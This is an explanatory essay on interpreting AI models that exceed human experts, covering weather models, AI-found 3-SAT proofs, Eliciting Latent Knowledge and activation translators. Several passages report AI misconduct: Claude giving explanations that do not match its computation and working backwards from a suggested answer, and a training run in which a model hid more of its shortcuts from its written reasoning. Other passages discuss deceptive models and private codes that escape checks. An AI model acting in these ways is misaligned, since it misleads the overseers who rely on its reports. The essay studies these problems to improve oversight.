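AI weather models consistently fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, which is one test of whether a model's responses follow physical laws. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, which limits how far improved measurements can extend forecasts. If errors doubled every day regardless of size, making them a thousand times smaller would allow about ten more days of useful forecasts. In physics-based models, each further reduction in error adds less forecast time.

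In most AI weather models, tiny errors grow at about the same slow rate as larger ones. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. A physics-based model breaks down quickly when run in reverse, but their network made usefully accurate predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

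Pangu-Weather has four separately trained versions, which advance the forecast by 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that small errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version and much more realistically in the 1-hour version. But the 1-hour version gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Some of that loss could come from having to run the 1-hour version 24 times as often. But they again found that more realistic behaviour came with worse forecasts in a simplified system where they could also add the missing small-scale variables.

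A network can therefore be more accurate because it doesn't fully follow the physics. An explanation of GraphCast as solving the equations of the atmosphere would probably be wrong about small scales, even if it fitted large ones well.

Newer models that produce many possible forecasts have some of the same problems. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. The three that learned entirely from data had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but didn't transfer it from small scales to large ones as expected. NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations, did transfer energy as expected, but it too failed to reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. These results come from forecasts that started on a single day.

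### Weather without precedent

A network that has learned physics, and not just familiar patterns, should also be able to forecast events more extreme than any in its training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list forecasting these "gray swans" among the known failures of AI models. Several studies from October 2026 partly conflict with this, at least for records at particular places. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models that give a range of forecasts predicted record-breaking heat better than the leading physics-based system, in every region and at every lead time the study considered. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most of the variables it examined.

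Much of the earlier failure seems to come from asking for a single forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 °C and the record is 41. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast 40, so it will miss the record even if it has learned the correct probabilities. A model that forecasts a range of outcomes can report a 50% chance of a record. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) also found that physics-based models tend to score better when researchers count only cases where an extreme event happened, while AI models tend to score better when false alarms are penalised heavily.

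These results remove one argument against AI models having learned physics, but they are not strong evidence that the models have. A heatwave can break the record in one place and still resemble heatwaves elsewhere in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models learn from similar events in other regions. A storm stronger than any in the training data, from any region, would be a harder test.

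### From lawful behaviour to an internal account

Beylich and colleagues describe three things an AI weather model might be doing: interpolating between situations it has seen, implicitly solving the known equations, or using a new representation of the physics. If the model's behaviour obeys physical laws, that is evidence against crude interpolation, but it is still hard to tell which of the other two the model is doing.

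In the experiment with the air at rest, Hakim and Masanam used the 1-hour, 3-hour and 6-hour versions of Pangu-Weather, so the successive maps apparently came from different networks. Together the maps show air moving towards the low and gradually turning. But the 6-hour network can go straight to the final, balanced winds without representing anything in between. Someone who explained that network as simulating the gradual turn would predict its output correctly but could still be wrong about its steps.

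The same question arises for GraphCast, whose 16 layers might each move a cyclone forward by about 22 minutes, or might make a rough six-hour forecast and then refine it. Beylich and colleagues found that the layers add large-scale changes first and finer detail later, which favours refinement. But they read each layer through a conversion trained to match the network's final activations, which would tend to make even a calculation that steps forward in time look like a series of rough final forecasts.

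Liu, Li and colleagues found that the leading cyclone features in early layers better match the storm's current position, while those from layer 8 onwards better match its position six hours later. This fits both accounts, because GraphCast receives the current weather and outputs the later weather. ERA5 has hourly data, so researchers could also compare each layer's features with the storm's position one, two or three hours ahead. If the best match moved steadily forward through the layers, that would favour the step-by-step account, while a sudden jump to six hours would count against it.

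Researchers could also combine the two kinds of test to study feature 3243. Multiplying the feature can strengthen an existing storm, but it can't create one where the feature is zero. They could instead copy its activations from Ida to a calm patch of warm ocean. If GraphCast uses the feature to represent a cyclone, a strong enough copy should grow into a storm in moist air and die out in dry air, as the disturbances did in Pangu-Weather. If a storm appeared even in dry air, the feature would be closer to an instruction to add a cyclone to the forecast.

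## Explaining general AI models that exceed human experts

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it, which isn't possible with AlphaZero, ESMFold or GraphCast. But people also give language models tasks with no outcome truth, such as advising on economic policy, where nobody may ever find out whether the model's advice was the best available.

Mathematics is a useful place to start, because a computer can check a proof even when most experts can't follow it.

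### A proof explains the result

In October 2026, a model at OpenAI and another at Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used since 1999 to argue that many problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula like

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)

With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The hypothesis says that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the algorithm in OpenAI's paper. In place of a fixed c, it has a multiple of

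log log n / √(log n)

which shrinks towards zero as n grows, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ variables and about 0.3 for 2¹⁰²⁴.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. Every possible test would therefore run an exhaustive search, so only the proof can establish that the algorithm is faster.

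Both companies put their proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer checks the proof only against the written statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended claim. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement and found it correct, for a slightly weaker bound. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes what can go wrong. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When one team had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean, the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation by assuming two deep theorems that the disproof depends on.

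Someone can also check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls his graduate adviser asking him to read a difficult manuscript. He spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step, but when the adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he writes, "I had nothing." The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

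Within days of the 3-SAT result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler proofs of it, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. Fortnow also notes that the result speeds up the simulation of nondeterministic Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can guess. Two weeks later, Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, improved that simulation to match the savings for 3-SAT. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that the refutation also disproves a related hypothesis, which neither company's paper mentions. This is good evidence of transfer, because people used the ideas to get results that the models had not given them.

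### How the model found the proof

O'Donnell's proof would read the same if a person had discovered the algorithm. Simplifying a proof may even remove clues about how the model found it, since the model may have taken a different route.

A proof contains some clues about how it was found. Anthropic's paper cites work on tensor networks and on octonions, which are eight-dimensional numbers, so ideas from these areas may have helped with the discovery. But Anthropic's researchers worked with its language model, Claude, to improve the presentation afterward, and either could have added the citations then.

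The text the model wrote while working is a better record. According to Anthropic, Claude found the core algorithm without human input, using 14 million output tokens (words or pieces of words). At 250 words a minute, a person would need around 700 hours to read that much. The text could show which approaches Claude tried and when it dropped them, but not necessarily why a particular idea came up.

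Anthropic gives more detail about another result, a new lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After a staff member asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands over a day and a half. Claude also wrote an explanation of how it reached the result. Researchers can search the logs for any numerical check that Claude reports using to rule out an idea, but they would need evidence from inside the network to test a claim that an analogy suggested the winning idea.

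### Letting the model teach

Been Kim and colleagues, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want to make more use of a model's ability to explain itself. In their approach, agentic interpretability, the model helps a person understand it through conversation, keeping track of what the person knows and where they are confused.

Their chess example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, then choose puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. The player could ask questions, which the grandmasters in the earlier study could not do. This could especially help with teaching machine-unique concepts, because the model can keep trying new examples until the player understands.

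When researchers test the student on new cases, the score depends on whether they take the correct answers from the model's verdicts or from the concept's activation inside the network. Suppose a model teaches someone its notion of a "promising" proof strategy, and the person then judges 100 new strategies. The person agrees with the model's verdicts on 85, but with the concept's activation on only 60. The person has learned to predict what the model says about promising strategies, but has learned rather little about the concept the researchers were trying to teach.

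Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agentic interpretability is hard to evaluate, because people know different things and every conversation goes differently. They suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for human learners. This substitution may be unreliable, since language models in the chess and circuit experiments preferred or benefited from explanations that helped people less.

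They also concede that the approach may fail with a model that deliberately misleads people, and say that direct inspection of the network may be better for high-stakes uses. A possible compromise is to question the model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with the effects of each change. This would be a demanding test if researchers knew what each change should do. Otherwise, they may be unable to tell an honest but surprising answer from a false one.

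### Accounts that don't match the computation

An explanation can be wrong without any deception. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers short questions. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* credits the method to Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues. The method uses sparse substitutes for parts of the network being studied, as does later work on the chess network BT4.

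Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied this method to 36 + 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

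This mismatch isn't very surprising, because Claude learned to explain addition from text people wrote but learned to do addition by being trained to predict the right answer. Nothing in that training requires its explanation to match its method. The school method also gives 95, so Claude's explanation is correct about arithmetic and has behavioural faithfulness, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness.

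Claude explained its work less accurately on harder questions. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and suggested that the answer was 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3, but Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The trace indicated that Claude had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a cosine that fit. Fortune (2025) quotes Josh Batson, one of the researchers, on other cases in which Claude described a calculation but the team found "no evidence at all" that it had happened.

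The addition result is the stronger of these findings because the researchers found a different method that accounts for the answer. Failing to find any calculation is less conclusive, since the tracing method misses part of what the network does. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They could also recognise both ways of adding, but they might not recognise the method a model uses to discover a new theorem.

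Reasoning that a model writes down before it answers is more likely to be part of the computation, because the model reads its earlier text as it continues. Claude probably could not have found the 3-SAT algorithm without writing anything down. But training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the main figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

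If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving slightly when it was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was not part of any production model, and other models may respond differently. But the result suggests that a model's reasoning is more useful as evidence if developers don't train the model to make that reasoning look good.

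### The diamond in the vault

Perhaps developers could train a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains why this is difficult when people can't check what the model says.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network takes a plan for operating the vault and predicts what the security camera will show. People choose plans whose predicted video looks good. But suppose that under one plan a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then takes the real one. The predicted video still looks good. If the network predicts it by modeling what happens in the vault, it must represent the picture and the theft somewhere in its activations.

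The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label some training cases, and training rewards the reporter for matching the labels. A reporter could match them by translating what the predictor represents about the diamond, or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe and outputting that. Christiano and colleagues call the first kind of reporter a direct translator and the second a human simulator.

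| What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a picture | Diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

If the training cases include only the first two situations, both reporters get every answer right, and nobody can tell from their answers which one training has produced. Adding hidden thefts doesn't help unless people notice them. With 980 ordinary cases and 20 thefts that fool the people labelling them, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 980. Training would then favour the simulator, even though it is wrong about the 20 thefts, where people most need the truth.

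### Proposed remedies

People could improve the labels by installing more cameras, taking more time over each case or getting help from other AI models. This would catch more thefts, but a human simulator could learn to predict what these better-informed people would believe. The simulator would then go wrong only when a trick fooled them too.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to model how people reason, which seems much harder than reading off a fact that the predictor already represents. This penalty could fail if the predictor represents the diamond and the vault through concepts that people lack, since translating those concepts could require a more complicated reporter than simulating a person would. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, because translation could also take longer than simulation.

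Another idea is to look for answers that are logically consistent, which doesn't require labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues gave a language model statements and their negations, then trained a probe on its activations to minimise

loss = (p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

where p is the probability the probe gives the statement and q the probability it gives the negation. The first term requires the two to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half. On average, the probe answered questions more accurately than the model did when asked directly.

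For the hidden theft, though, a direct translator might give "the diamond is in the vault" a probability of 0.1 and its negation 0.9, while a human simulator might give 0.9 and 0.1. Both have a loss of 0.01. The human simulator's answers are consistent too, because people are usually consistent about their false beliefs. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) proves that many features unrelated to truth can satisfy this kind of test, and reports experiments where such methods found the most prominent feature of the text, such as a character's stated opinion.

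Experiments on models with deliberate flaws are more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe trained on prompts without "Bob" could still find the right answer in the activations when "Bob" appeared and the model answered wrongly. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than any used to train the probe.

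In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, whereas Mallen and colleagues test methods on actual networks. A method that fails in a plausible case could still work well in practice. But Mallen and colleagues built the mistakes into the quirky models and knew the right answers. A model that outperforms all human experts may represent the truth in a form that is harder for a probe to find, and without the right answers, nobody could measure how much of it the probe recovered.

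The Alignment Research Center later proposed looking for unusual reasons behind a model's predictions instead of trying to get truthful reports from it. Researchers would first explain why the predicted video shows a diamond in ordinary cases. The reason is presumably that the diamond is there. They would then flag any case where this explanation doesn't account for the predicted video. This should catch a picture of the diamond placed in front of the camera, even if nobody has thought of that trick. The explanation could be a mathematical object that people can't follow, but it would need to cover the ordinary cases very well, and nobody has such an explanation for a large model.

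### Translating activations into language

Researchers have begun to build something like the reporter. LatentQA, an approach from 2024, trains a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles*, a December 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, trained such models on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text surrounding the point from which the activations came. The correct answer to that task is the text itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text.

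Karvonen and colleagues tested the translators on models with hidden information. For example, researchers can train a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then ask the translator for the word. The translators' training included no activations from models altered this way. On all four main tasks, the best translators did at least as well as other methods that use a model's internals, and on three they beat every other method tested.

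Hidden information makes a good test because the translator can't find the answer in the prompt. Earlier evaluations often lacked this safeguard, and *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that methods with no access to the activations could do well on existing benchmarks. A translator might recover the prompt from the activations and then answer from its own general knowledge. If it described a chess model as focused on protecting its king, that description could be based on what most players would think in that position.

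Training a translator raises the same difficulty as the vault. Researchers can reward it for naming a secret word because they chose the word, but they can't reward it for correctly explaining why Claude tried a certain construction in the 3-SAT proof, because they don't know the answer. They have to hope that a translator trained on known cases will keep translating in unknown ones, rather than start giving explanations that sound plausible to people.

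Reconstruction can partly check a translator's description of a model's activations, even when no one knows the correct description. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations from it. If the rebuilt activations can replace the originals without changing the original model's output much, the description must contain most of the relevant information. However, two models trained together could develop a private code in which an ordinary word stands for something else. Researchers could test for this by paraphrasing the description before the second model sees it, since a paraphrase should preserve the ordinary meaning but disrupt a code.

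Researchers can check individual claims by intervening on the model. Suppose a translator describes a model as having chosen a proof by contradiction before writing the first line. Researchers could replace the relevant activations with ones that the translator describes as a proof by induction. If the model then writes an inductive proof, the translator's descriptions have correctly predicted the effect of the change, which merely plausible descriptions would probably fail to do.

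### Full mechanisms or useful results

Researchers have disagreed about whether to keep looking for a complete explanation, given so many obstacles. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a practical problem, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on a task with a clear result. One reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Earlier that year, the team had reported that probes based on SAE features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data.

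Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the whole field to judge research partly by the decisions it makes possible. They ask how precisely a study specifies an action and how well it tests that action. They cite a benchmark on which prompting or further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They don't require every study to have an immediate use, and they credit exploratory work with making later applications possible.

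Judging explanations by their practical usefulness is attractive for superhuman models because it doesn't require a known algorithm to compare them against. An explanation that helps engineers fix a fault is useful if the fix works on new cases, even if the explanation leaves out most of the network. Practical tests also expose weak methods quickly. Without them, a researcher can spend years refining an elegant account of a feature that hardly affects the model's behavior.

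A useful result needs a control experiment as much as an explanation does, because an intervention that works for the wrong reason may stop working when the model or the task changes. Orgad and colleagues list the grandmaster study as an example of concrete, well-validated work, although it had no control experiment to show whether the concept vectors mattered.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the search for full mechanisms in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He argues that understanding a mechanism helps people distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it acts honestly only when it expects a check. He also expects this understanding to carry over better to new situations. He thinks the work has a clear measure of progress, because researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and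 see whether the circuit still does the task.

Gao and colleagues recently tried to make language models easier to understand by training them with most of their weights at zero. One such model decided whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark using a circuit small enough for a person to follow completely. But these models need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method also explains only new models built to be understood, not the strongest existing ones.

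The two camps disagree less about methods than about which failures matter most. The pragmatic approach seems clearly better for faults that people can recognise, since they can test a remedy without understanding everything else. It is weaker against faults that nobody can recognise from the output. Researchers can practise on planted secrets and quirky models, but good results there may not carry over, as KataGo's developers found when new attacks beat defences that had stopped the old ones. A full mechanism would cover faults of this second kind, if anyone could find it and people could understand it. For now, the strongest argument for continuing the ambitious work is that no other approach is a good substitute for it on these faults, but it has explained little of any large model, which is the strongest argument against depending on it.

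Park suggests a way to rely less on both. When a model's reasoning has serious consequences, it should have to state its main claims in a form a computer can check, with a proof or other certificate. People could then trust the conclusion without trusting the model's account of itself, as they can with the 3-SAT algorithm. Park accepts that a valid proof can rest on a false premise. In the vault example, a model could use the premise that the camera shows the room to prove that the diamond is safe, even though the thief has made that premise false.
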